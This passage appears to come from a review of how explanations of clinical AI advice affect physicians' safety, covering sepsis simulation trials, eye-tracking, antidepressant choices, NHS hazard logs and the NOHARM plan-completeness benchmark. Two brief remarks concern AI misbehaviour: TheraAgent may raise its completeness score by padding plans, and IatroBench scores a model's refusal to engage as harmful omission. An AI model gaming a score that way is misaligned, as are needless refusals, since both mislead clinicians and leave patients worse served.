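To combine both kinds of error, researchers need to know how often the advice is unsafe and how bad each error is:

expected harm per decision = q·a·H + (1 − q)·(1 − b)·h

Here q is the share of advice that is unsafe, a is the share of unsafe advice that clinicians follow, and b is the share of sound advice that they follow. H is the average harm of following unsafe advice, and h is the average harm of rejecting sound advice. The left-hand term is the harm from over-reliance and the right-hand term is the harm from under-reliance.

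In an invented example, one recommendation in ten is unsafe (q = 0.1), H = 10 and h = 2. Without explanations, clinicians follow 40% of the unsafe advice and 70% of the sound advice. With explanations, they follow 50% of the unsafe advice and 85% of the sound advice.

without explanations: 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.40 + 0.54 = 0.94

with explanations: 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.50 + 0.27 = 0.77

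| Per 100 decisions | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations followed | 4 | 5 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 27 | 13.5 |
| Total harm, weighted by severity | 94 | 77 |

Expected harm falls by 18%, so the explanation makes care safer by this measure. But clinicians now act on unsafe advice in 5 decisions per 100 instead of 4. If only those errors are severe enough to cross the threshold, the rate of severe harm rises by a quarter. If a hospital introduced explanations to help its physicians catch dangerous advice, the physicians would catch less of it.

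The explanation reduced total harm, but only by persuading physicians to accept good advice. The hospital might reasonably keep it, but would need a separate safeguard against unsafe recommendations, because the explanation did not provide one. The hospital should also look for a way to present the advice that brings the same benefit without the additional dangerous orders.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the weights. With the other numbers fixed, the explanation changes expected harm by 0.01H − 0.27, so it does more harm than good once H exceeds 27. At that threshold, following unsafe advice is 13.5 times as bad as rejecting sound advice, which is not an extreme ratio if unsafe advice can kill and rejecting sound advice usually means a slower recovery. With the original weights, the result also reverses if more than about 23% of the advice is unsafe. A system could exceed that rate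 when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data.

The formula also assumes that clinicians who reject unsafe advice then do something harmless, which isn't guaranteed. To be realistic, h must average over all rejections of sound advice, including the many that do no harm because the patient has other acceptable treatments. H is also an average, so an H of 10 could describe a steady run of moderate injuries or a few deaths among many harmless errors. A study that reports expected harm should therefore also report the rate of severe harm.

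Some evidence suggests that giving reasons can increase acceptance of both good and bad advice, as it did among the lay participants in Xu and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment. Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern among physicians. When the system was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they judged that at least one citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not. When the system was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they saw support for the system's answer in the citations, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

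The result does not show that the citations caused the difference. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages generously. Every physician saw citations, so no group received advice alone, and 48 decisions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that physicians can protect themselves from wrong answers by checking the sources, at least when the passages discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

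### Intensive-care doctors and sepsis

Researchers at Imperial College London have studied treatment advice directly, in experiments on sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids given through a vein and drugs called vasopressors to raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, and too much can also cause serious harm. Doctors given the same patient often choose quite different doses.

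In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set both doses for the next hour in a series of computerised cases. Each doctor saw some patients with no further information, some with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and an explanation. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a system trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 patients. Reinforcement learning searches for the decisions that lead to the best long-term results.

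Adding an explanation to the recommendation made little difference to how far doctors changed their doses on average. Compared with no advice, the recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

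This was an early test of one simple kind of explanation. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group, and the explanation listed the five features that made the patient most typical of the group. This explained why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the recommended dose would help. Some doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also did not separate safe recommendations from unsafe ones, so the experiment measured influence but could not show whether a shift of 90 ml an hour would help or harm a given patient.

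### Unsafe advice at the bedside

A later experiment addressed safety more directly. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a member of the research team playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician assessed the patient, set the two doses, then saw an AI recommendation on a screen and could change the order. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. One unsafe recommendation greatly increased the vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

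Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). The researchers also asked whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Physicians would have stopped 29% of the 152 safe recommendations and 83% of the 76 unsafe ones, letting about 13 unsafe recommendations through.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. This includes physicians who would not have stopped the advice themselves but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A safety measure should give credit for asking, since it is sensible and the colleague probably would have stopped the advice. But the 92% would apply only on a ward where a senior colleague is available and gets the answer right, while the 83% reflects the physicians' own judgement. Junior physicians asked for help 70% of the time and senior ones 28%, so the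 juniors' safety depended more on having such a colleague.

Rejecting 29% of the safe advice may have done little harm, because physicians who stopped a safe recommendation would have given their own dose instead, which might have been just as good. In the formula, the share of sound advice rejected was fairly high, but h may have been close to zero.

The question about stopping the machine also does not fully measure what the physicians ordered, because a physician can refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still change the order partway towards it. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe recommendations were further from what the physicians had planned, which allowed larger changes. Relative to that distance, though, unsafe advice did not have significantly less influence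 than safe advice.

Most of them probably did not go far enough to endanger a real patient. Among 19 physicians whose eye movements the team analysed separately, final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 units from the unsafe recommendation and 0.04 from the safe one. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for help. But an average cannot rule out a few dangerous orders, and scoring each final dose as safe or unsafe would have answered the question more directly.

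In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's decision to stop or accept the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, moved from stopping it to accepting it. The number is small, but it is a reminder that a colleague can also argue for bad advice.

Every trial in the simulated ward included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they raised or lowered the 83%. The screen displayed four kinds at once. One described how much better the recommended dose was supposed to be than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the risk of death. A third listed the five most important features, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

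### Where the physicians looked

The eye-tracking data offer indirect evidence on whether the explanations helped. Defenders of explanations generally assume that a physician who sees questionable advice will examine the reasons, notice an omission or error, and reject the advice. If they are right, physicians should look longer at the explanations when the advice is unsafe.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted how often 19 of the physicians fixed their gaze on each part of the room. The physicians looked at the whole AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Fixations on the recommendation accounted for nearly all of that difference. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.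 The physicians also did not return to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more often after unsafe advice.

The simplest reading, for which the evidence is weak, is that the physicians recognised extreme doses and did not need the explanation to reject them. Physicians fixated on explanations a quarter more often on average in unsafe cases, and 19 people were too few to tell whether that was chance. The study also compared safe cases with unsafe ones, not physicians who rejected unsafe advice with those who accepted it. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong relationship between how much physicians looked at explanations and how much the advice influenced them.

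A more serious problem is that the researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. A physician who studied the explanation for a dangerous dose would have seen the same reasons given for the safe one, so closer reading could reveal little about the error. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that explanations protect physicians from unsafe advice, but it was hardly a fair test of explanations that might expose a mistake.

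The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at it. Someone relying on the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations succeeded.

### Choosing an antidepressant

An earlier experiment on treatment did include advice without explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Each clinician chose five times without advice and twelve times with a recommendation that the researchers had simulated. Eight of the twelve recommendations were sound and four were wrong.

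Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes, to test whether the mere presence of a reason affected people. A feature-based explanation listed four relevant items from the patient's history. The third kind gave prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone who cannot sleep.

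Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one or 1 for the best. Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. Their scores with advice were:

| Explanation | Sound advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

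Jacobs and colleagues report that wrong advice with the feature-based explanation significantly lowered clinicians' scores, but this holds only in comparison with no advice. Compared with the same wrong advice unexplained, the explanation lowered scores by 0.036, which is well within what chance could produce. The prescribing rules raised scores on wrong advice by 0.029, which is just as uncertain. When the advice was sound, both kinds of explanation changed scores by less than 0.005. The experiment shows that wrong advice can worsen treatment choices and that these explanations did not reliably prevent it, but it does not establish that the explanations caused additional harm.

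The clinicians' larger problem may have been relying too little on the simulated system. They would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, including the wrong ones, but they averaged 0.356 with its help, almost exactly what they scored alone. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. An explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept more of the sound advice could have improved their scores considerably, but none in the study did.

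These scores also measure safety only indirectly. In one case the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, which makes the drug less suitable. A drug that is unlikely to work could receive the same zero as one that might injure the patient. Weighting errors by severity would distinguish the two and could change which explanation scores best.

### Deciding what counts as unsafe

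All these measures require someone to decide which advice is unsafe, and in sepsis there is often no agreed answer. The Imperial group developed its criteria in an earlier assessment of the AI Clinician, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), where it used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards. One was leaving a patient with very low blood pressure without vasopressors and with little or no fluid. Another was giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The other two were withholding fluid from a patient who probably lacked it and giving large amounts to a patient who already had too much.

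In hospital records, the researchers found that clinicians had given neither vasopressors nor adequate fluid at 53.7% of the 29,089 decision points where a patient's blood pressure was very low. Clinicians had given the maximum vasopressor dose at only 2.5% of decision points where blood pressure was high.

When a rule labels over half of clinicians' decisions unsafe, bad practice may be widespread, or the rule may leave out a good reason for those decisions. The records give some support to the second explanation. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate the low blood pressure. A study that used this rule to score physicians would count some careful decisions as errors.

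The researchers avoided most of these disputes in the simulated ward by making the unsafe doses extreme. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the researchers' "safe" and "unsafe" labels 93% of the time. Using extreme doses makes the labels more credible but the results less general, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that it could overstate how often physicians stop unsafe advice. The result is also somewhat circular, because they designed the unsafe recommendations so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and then found that most clinicians rejected them. The 83% mainly measures how often physicians notice an error that their colleagues would also notice, and explanations may matter more for subtler errors.

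In the antidepressant experiment, the score for each drug was the most common rating among the five experts, so three of them could determine it even if the other two disagreed. Most of the participating clinicians prescribe these drugs in their work, so their low scores may partly reflect legitimate differences of opinion.

Expert agreement has a further weakness when a system aims to improve on current practice. The system's most valuable advice might be a dose that few doctors would choose, and a panel could label that dose unsafe because it is unfamiliar. Physicians who rejected it would then appear to have acted safely. Only the outcomes of patients who receive such doses can show whether the panel was right.

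For most experiments, a panel of specialists is still the best available judge of safety, and Festor and colleagues recommend one, possibly together with legal standards for when a doctor would be liable. Researchers should decide which recommendations count as unsafe before the experiment starts, and report how much the panel agreed. They should also report results for disputed recommendations separately, because an explanation may appear to improve safety only when those recommendations are counted as unsafe.

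### Linking explanations to named hazards

Hospitals usually have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use without waiting for an ideal trial. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to produce formal safety documents, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that deploy it. These documents include a hazard log, which lists each known hazard and its controls, and a safety case, which contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard specifies how explanations of an AI system should contribute to these documents.

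*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF), which adds explanations to existing clinical safety documents at five points. When developers look for hazards, they examine which features the model relies on overall. During testing, they check whether the explanations for individual cases make clinical sense, and clinicians then assess whether the explanations are understandable and usable. Before release, developers record in the safety case how they controlled each risk. After release, the organisation monitors whether the explanations change over time.

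Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. A SHAP analysis showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients whose sepsis looked unusual, and this risk was recorded in the hazard log. After the developers added data and retrained the model, further analyses showed a better balance of features, and these results became evidence in the safety case.

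This is a better use of explanations than displaying them and hoping clinicians notice the problem. It ties an explanation to a specific way a patient could be harmed and makes someone responsible for dealing with that risk. But the example is invented, and nobody has tested the framework in a working NHS service. A better balance of features also does not prove that the retrained model misses fewer patients, since a model can rely on sensible features and still make dangerous errors. Gigiu accepts that explanations should support other safety tests, not replace them.

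The framework mainly treats explanations as evidence about hazards in the model, though it also allows for problems with how clinicians interpret them. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) focus on these problems in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. The hazards they list for diagnostic systems include excessive reliance on the AI, unwarranted aversion to it, and unclear or inconsistent explanations. They then identify how each hazard could lead to harm through something the clinician or the system does, fails to do or does at the wrong time. The same approach would suit treatment, where a clear explanation can also be hazardous if it makes unsafe advice persuasive.

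For the gentamicin system, a hazard log could record the danger of giving a full dose to a patient with failing kidneys. It could list two causes: the model does not adequately account for kidney function, and its explanation draws attention to blood pressure and lactate instead. One control would be to block the recommendation until the system has a recent kidney result. To find out whether the explanation adds to the danger, the hospital would have to compare how often physicians order the full dose with and without the explanation. ECSF does not require that comparison. It also provides no severity scale, so the hospital would have to decide how many delayed or rejected antibiotics are as bad as one patient's kidney failure.

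## Whether the plan contains everything the patient needs

Blocking the full dose of gentamicin would protect the invented patient's kidneys but would not treat the sepsis. The patient still needs another antibiotic, fluid, blood cultures and continued kidney monitoring. A physician who avoids an error of commission by stopping the dangerous dose would still make several errors of omission by forgetting these steps.

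Plan completeness measures these omissions as the share of needed actions that the final plan contains. If the system leaves out the blood culture and the physician adds it, the plan gets full credit.

### Complete explanations and complete plans

XAI researchers also call explanations complete, in two senses. An explanation can be complete because it covers all the reasons behind a model's output, or because its attributions add up exactly to the output, as SHAP's do once the average output is included. Attributions that add up can still fail to show interactions between inputs.

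An explanation can be complete in both senses while the plan is badly incomplete. Suppose the gentamicin system uses only blood pressure, lactate and age, each of which affects the output separately. Its average output is 0.30, and for this patient it shows:

0.30 + 0.28 (blood pressure) + 0.24 (lactate) − 0.02 (age) = 0.80

The explanation leaves nothing out and the sum is exact, but the plan consists of only one drug. The explanation could not include a reason for taking a blood culture because the system never evaluated that option.

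A test of language models in cancer care found a similar gap between reasons and plans. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, gave 30 models the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. They scored each response separately on whether it used the important evidence in the record and whether its decisions were appropriate. When the task was to choose the examinations a patient still needed, GPT-5.1 and HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, had similar scores for their use of evidence, 94.3 and 93.1 out of 100. For the decisions themselves, GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 and HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 37.3.

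One model used evidence better than another but made worse treatment decisions. Baichuan-M2-32B scored 90.6 for evidence and 69.3 for decisions, while GPT-5.1 scored 82.6 and 94.3. A physician therefore cannot infer that a plan is good because the argument for it is well supported. These scores do not measure the completeness of an explanation in either XAI sense, since an explanation can use the right evidence and still omit some of the model's reasons.

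### Why omissions are easy to miss

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains why omissions are harder to correct than false statements in notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. A clinician who reads a false statement can delete it, but has to notice that omitted information is missing and then reconstruct it from memory. The paper cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content.

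*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that search a long medical record. A physician who does not know that the record mentions a drug allergy has no reason to suspect that the system missed it. The argument is based on how such systems work, and the article acknowledges that no large study of the resulting harm is known.

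Omissions from a treatment plan should be somewhat easier to catch, because physicians know from training what sepsis usually requires. But a physician checking an AI system's plan may look only at the actions on the screen. Researchers therefore need a list of what each patient needed that does not depend on the system's plan or the physician's review.

### How NOHARM scores a plan

The most developed method of this kind is NOHARM, a benchmark introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) and revised in July 2026. It uses 100 real electronic consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care physician at Stanford asked a specialist for advice about a patient. The revision adds ten altered versions of each case, 1,000 in all, to test whether a system's advice holds up when the input changes.

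For each case, the researchers compiled a list of actions a physician might take. They asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions, merged the duplicates and checked the result by hand. This produced 4,249 actions, about 42 per case, including tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient. Three physicians, most of them specialists, then rated every action independently, which gave 12,747 ratings.

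The raters scored actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means that the patient should receive the action and that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means that carrying out the action could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 4 to 6 are for actions of uncertain value. The three raters were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time on the actions they considered clearly right or wrong.

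The system being tested then writes its plan in ordinary prose, and a language model acting as judge marks which of the listed actions the plan contains. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain actions receive one-third weighting. An action that the plan only partly covers earns half credit. The scores are:

recall = weight of appropriate actions in the plan ÷ weight of all appropriate actions for the patient

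precision = weight of appropriate actions in the plan ÷ weight of all listed actions in the plan

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Plan completeness is severity-weighted recall, the share of needed actions that the plan includes, weighted by severity. Precision falls when a plan includes actions that the patient did not need or that could do harm. F1 combines precision and recall and is low when either is low, so a plan with perfect precision and a recall of 0.2 scores only 0.33.

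By this method, the language models' plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. A plan that only reassured the patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so someone who checked the models' plans only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

The 80% figure partly reflects how the list works, since a case with many essential actions and few very dangerous ones offers more opportunities for severe omissions. The 2025 version compared language models of the time with a program that chose actions at random. Omissions made up about 64% of the random program's severe errors and 77% of the models'. The models left out essential actions disproportionately often, but by less than the 80% figure suggests.

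### Weak points in the scoring

Wu and colleagues weighted a severe harm 24 times as heavily as a mild one, without asking a panel whether it was 24 times as bad. They tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest for which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a hospital deciding whether a particular explanation does more good than harm would still need weights that it could defend as value judgements.

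The benchmark's half credit also works poorly for drugs, since a plan can get it by naming the correct drug with a different dose. If a panel had decided that the patient with failing kidneys needed a small dose of gentamicin, a physician who ordered the full dose could get half the credit for completeness. The score would reflect the danger only if the list included the full dose as a separate, harmful action.

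The list may have gaps. It began with suggestions from eight language models, so if all of them missed a necessary test and the physicians who checked the list did not add it, no plan would lose marks for leaving it out. A strange recommendation that matches nothing on the list also does not lower precision.

Finally, the judge has to recognise what a plan leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models used as judges tend to overlook omissions in clinical notes. NOHARM reduces this problem by giving the judge a list of actions to look for, which is easier than working out what might be missing. Its judges agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. But a list does not determine how strict the judge should be. In the study of clinical notes, the share of real notes with an omission to report ranged from 27.8% to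 96.5%, depending on the standard used.

### Scoring the sepsis case

Suppose two physicians receive the same advice about the invented patient, who has also been taking ibuprofen at home, a painkiller that can make failing kidneys worse. One physician sees the advice alone. The other also sees a revised explanation that mentions the patient's poor kidney function and recent confusion. Both reject gentamicin and order a safer antibiotic. A panel has listed five needed actions and given them these illustrative weights, which are simpler than NOHARM's:

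| Needed action | Weight | Plan made without explanation | Plan made with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an antibiotic that is safe for the kidneys | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Give fluid and check the response | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Take blood and urine cultures | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the kidney tests and measure urine output | 3 | No | Yes |
| Stop the ibuprofen | 2 | No | No |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 13 |

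The mention of kidney function reminds the second physician to repeat the kidney tests. The mention of confusion, which is common in sepsis, also leads the physician to order a head scan that the panel considers unnecessary and gives a weight of 2.

without explanation: recall = 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67; precision = 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0; F1 = 0.80

with explanation: recall = 13 ÷ 15 = 0.87; precision = 13 ÷ 15 = 0.87; F1 = 0.87

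The explanation made the plan more complete but also added unnecessary care, and the F1 score rose. Most physicians would probably consider the new plan better, since missing a further decline in kidney function is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. However, the higher F1 doesn't show that neither physician stopped the ibuprofen.

The 2025 version of NOHARM used a stricter measure, counting a plan as complete only if it contained every action whose omission could cause at least moderate harm. The best system produced a complete plan in 67.1% of cases and the worst in 28.2%. An all-or-nothing rule suits actions that work only together, but it discards too much information for comparing explanations. If stopping the ibuprofen were on the list of essential actions, both sepsis plans would count as incomplete and the measure would show no difference between them.

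### Whether completeness rewards overtreatment

One objection to measuring completeness is that physicians can raise their score by ordering everything. An extra test might be on the list of what the patient needs, and it can never lower recall. An explanation that mentioned many possible complications might score well simply because it frightened physicians into ordering more scans and blood tests. Patients would then face side effects, false alarms and delays.

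The usual advice is to report precision beside recall, as NOHARM does. A physician who orders everything has a recall of 1.0 but poor precision, while one who orders only a single essential drug has a precision of 1.0 but poor recall. The 2025 version of NOHARM also found that ordering less was not always safer. It measured "restraint", a form of precision that penalises only actions of uncertain value, and found that the safest systems had moderate restraint. Prompting the systems to recommend more freely made plans safer for GPT-5, which was already restrained, but less safe for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less restrained to begin with.

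This reply is correct but incomplete, because combining precision and recall into F1 brings back part of the problem. In the sepsis case, the plan made with the explanation has a higher F1 than the other plan as long as its unneeded actions have a total weight of less than 4.5. If they weigh 4, its F1 is 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the other plan. But if the weights represent possible harm, the plan with the higher F1 also has more potential harm, with 2 units from omissions and 4 from unneeded actions, compared with 5 for the other plan, all from omissions.

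NOHARM's weights also penalize minor overtreatment only slightly. Suppose the antibiotic and the fluid have weights of 24 each, the other three needed actions have 8 each, and the head scan, as a mild harm, has 1. The precision of the second plan is then 64 ÷ 65, or 0.98. Five unneeded tests of this kind would lower it only to 0.93. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so the weights exclude the cost of the tests and the delay to other patients.

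Any study of explanations should therefore report recall and precision separately, along with a count of unneeded actions. If an explanation adds one important action and four unneeded blood tests to the plan, the people who would pay for and carry out the tests should be able to see both numbers.

### Physicians using AI advice

Wu and colleagues also applied this scoring to physicians, in a randomised crossover study of 101 fully qualified generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and medical reference works but no AI, for two they also had a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and graded all 606 plans with the lists they had used for the language models.

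The physicians made better plans with AI, as measured by severity-weighted F1, but they often left out valuable actions that the AI had suggested. The researchers calculated the score the physicians would have received if they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans. This score was higher than both the physicians' actual score and that of GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians evidently contributed some useful actions that the AI had missed, so replacing their plans with its advice would have lost those actions.

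It is less clear why the physicians left the suggestions out. They may have disagreed with some, overlooked others in a long reply, or thought a few too obvious to type. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and the number of messages was unrelated to their score. However, they may have asked more about the cases they found hardest, which could hide a benefit from longer conversations.

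The study tested GPT-5.4's advice as a whole. The model may well have given reasons for its suggestions, but no group received the same suggestions without reasons, so the results can't be used to estimate the effect of explanations. The study does provide a workable measure and a specific problem for explanations to solve. A physician who sees "take blood cultures" in a list of ten items might skip it. One who also reads that the antibiotic can stop bacteria from growing in a later sample has a reason to take the cultures now. A fairly inexpensive trial could test whether such reasons would lead physicians to act on the suggestions that were neglected in this study.

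### What earns points in the management-reasoning trial

An earlier trial shows how much results depend on what researchers put on the scoring list. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 92 physicians to two groups of 46. Both groups could use their ordinary resources, and one could also use GPT-4. Participants had an hour to work through up to five written cases, which revealed new information in stages. For each case, a panel of five experts had agreed on a scoring list that tried to allow for different acceptable answers.

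*Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After adjustment for differences between participants and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The lists were meant to be exhaustive, so 40% was not a failing mark.

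The trial gave credit for correct items but did not penalise wrong ones, so it measured something like recall without precision. This scoring favours long answers, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a plan with more of the right actions takes more words. The true benefit to the plans' content is probably between 3.7 points and the unadjusted gain.

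Graders judged that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could have led to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. Mitchell (2025) announced in *Better Together*, a press release from one of the hospitals involved, that physicians using chatbots had made "safer decisions". The answers written with GPT-4 were more complete, but the trial's harm ratings give no good reason to call them safer.

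A further difficulty with studying explanations this way is that a scoring list can give many of its points for naming considerations rather than for deciding what to do. The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* prints the full list for one case, a 72-year-old woman who develops short episodes of an irregular heart rhythm after gallbladder surgery. Of the 23 points, 9 are for naming considerations, such as the patient's preferences, her stroke risk or the cost of a heart monitor, and only 2 are for deciding to start a full dose of a blood thinner.

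GPT-4's own answer to this case named two standard scores for judging the risks of stroke and bleeding, which would earn points, but it did not recommend for or against the drug. A physician could copy those considerations from an explanation and score higher without treating the patient any differently, so explanations would look useful in a trial almost automatically. The trial's list should contain only actions, and researchers who also want to know whether physicians understood the reasons should score that separately.

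### Separate scores for completeness and harm

In *TheraAgent*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2026) assessed completeness and harm separately when they compared an AI system's treatment plans with physicians'. The system drafts a plan, has a second component score it for qualities such as completeness and safety, and uses the criticism to revise it. It repeats this up to ten times.

Medical experts who did not know where each plan came from compared TheraAgent's plans with physicians' plans for 35 published cases. They preferred TheraAgent's overall in 86% of comparisons. Its plans won 71% of comparisons on completeness but only 51% on harm control. Some of the remaining harm-control comparisons may have been ties, so 51% could still be a modest advantage, but it is much smaller than the advantage on completeness. A reader who saw only the 86% might assume the plans were better in every respect.

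The difference is not very surprising, because TheraAgent revises its plans to raise a score that gives particular weight to completeness, and adding items is an easy way to raise it. A developer who tuned explanations to make physicians' plans more complete could run into the same problem, and would need a separate harm score to notice it.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people seeking medical help, also uses two scores. It grades harm from omission on a scale of 0 to 4 and harm from wrong statements on a scale of 0 to 3. A model that refuses to engage receives the worst omission score, even though it has said nothing false. The scales differ in length and meaning, so subtracting one score from the other would not give a meaningful result, but using both prevents a system from appearing safe by avoiding the question.

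### How an explanation can reveal or hide a gap

Explanations usually give reasons for what the system recommends, so an action missing from the plan has no reason attached to it. A physician can discover the omission only indirectly, for example when an explanation doesn't mention the kidneys and the physician starts to doubt the rest of the plan.

Gaps could be easier to see if the explanation listed the patient's problems and placed the planned actions beside each one. The sepsis plan would then show an antibiotic beside the infection, fluid beside the low blood pressure and nothing beside the failing kidneys. This would work only if the list of problems were complete, and a system that had missed the kidney failure might omit both the problem and its treatment. Drawing the list from the patient's record, or having the physician write it, would reduce that risk.

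An explanation can also make an incomplete plan look finished. Wu and colleagues give the example of a woman with advanced skin cancer who reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Her physician asks whether she can continue the drug. The weaker of two AI answers recommends another infusion, on the grounds that she has no alternatives and wants to go on. It adds drugs to prevent a reaction, a slower drip, frequent checks, a warning to the patient and a rule for when to stop.

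That answer is orderly and reasoned, and each precaution is sensible if the infusion goes ahead. But it omits the instruction to cancel the next dose and send her urgently to an allergy specialist, which the stronger answer includes. The two answers, at least in abbreviated form, have the same number of items, so a physician who judged completeness by appearance could not tell them apart. The careful precautions might even make the weaker answer more convincing.

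Asking a system for a more thorough answer does not reliably fix incomplete plans. Zhang and colleagues found that all 30 models made worse decisions when the request was broad, and that detailed, checklist-like requests improved the decisions. But these requests also led the models to make more claims that the patient's record did not support and to follow safety requirements less well. A checklist can prompt a system to include an action it would have omitted, but also to write something under every heading whether or not the record justifies it.

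Whether an explanation helps on balance depends on two things that clinicians do with advice. They adopt some of the needed actions it contains, and they add some of the needed actions it lacks. If s is the share of needed actions that the advice contains, a is the share of those that clinicians adopt, and g is the share of the missing ones that they add themselves, all weighted by severity, then:

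plan completeness = s·a + (1 − s)·g

In an invented example, the advice contains 80% of the actions patients need. Without an explanation, clinicians adopt 70% of the advised actions and add half of the missing ones. With an explanation, they adopt 85% of the advised actions but add only 20% of the missing ones, because the plan now looks finished.

without explanation: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

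with explanation: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72

With the explanation, plans become more complete overall even though clinicians catch far fewer of the system's omissions. If the advice contained less than two-thirds of what patients needed, the same explanation would make plans less complete. A hospital could therefore see good results when it uses the explanation with a thorough system, then poor results after moving it to a less thorough one.

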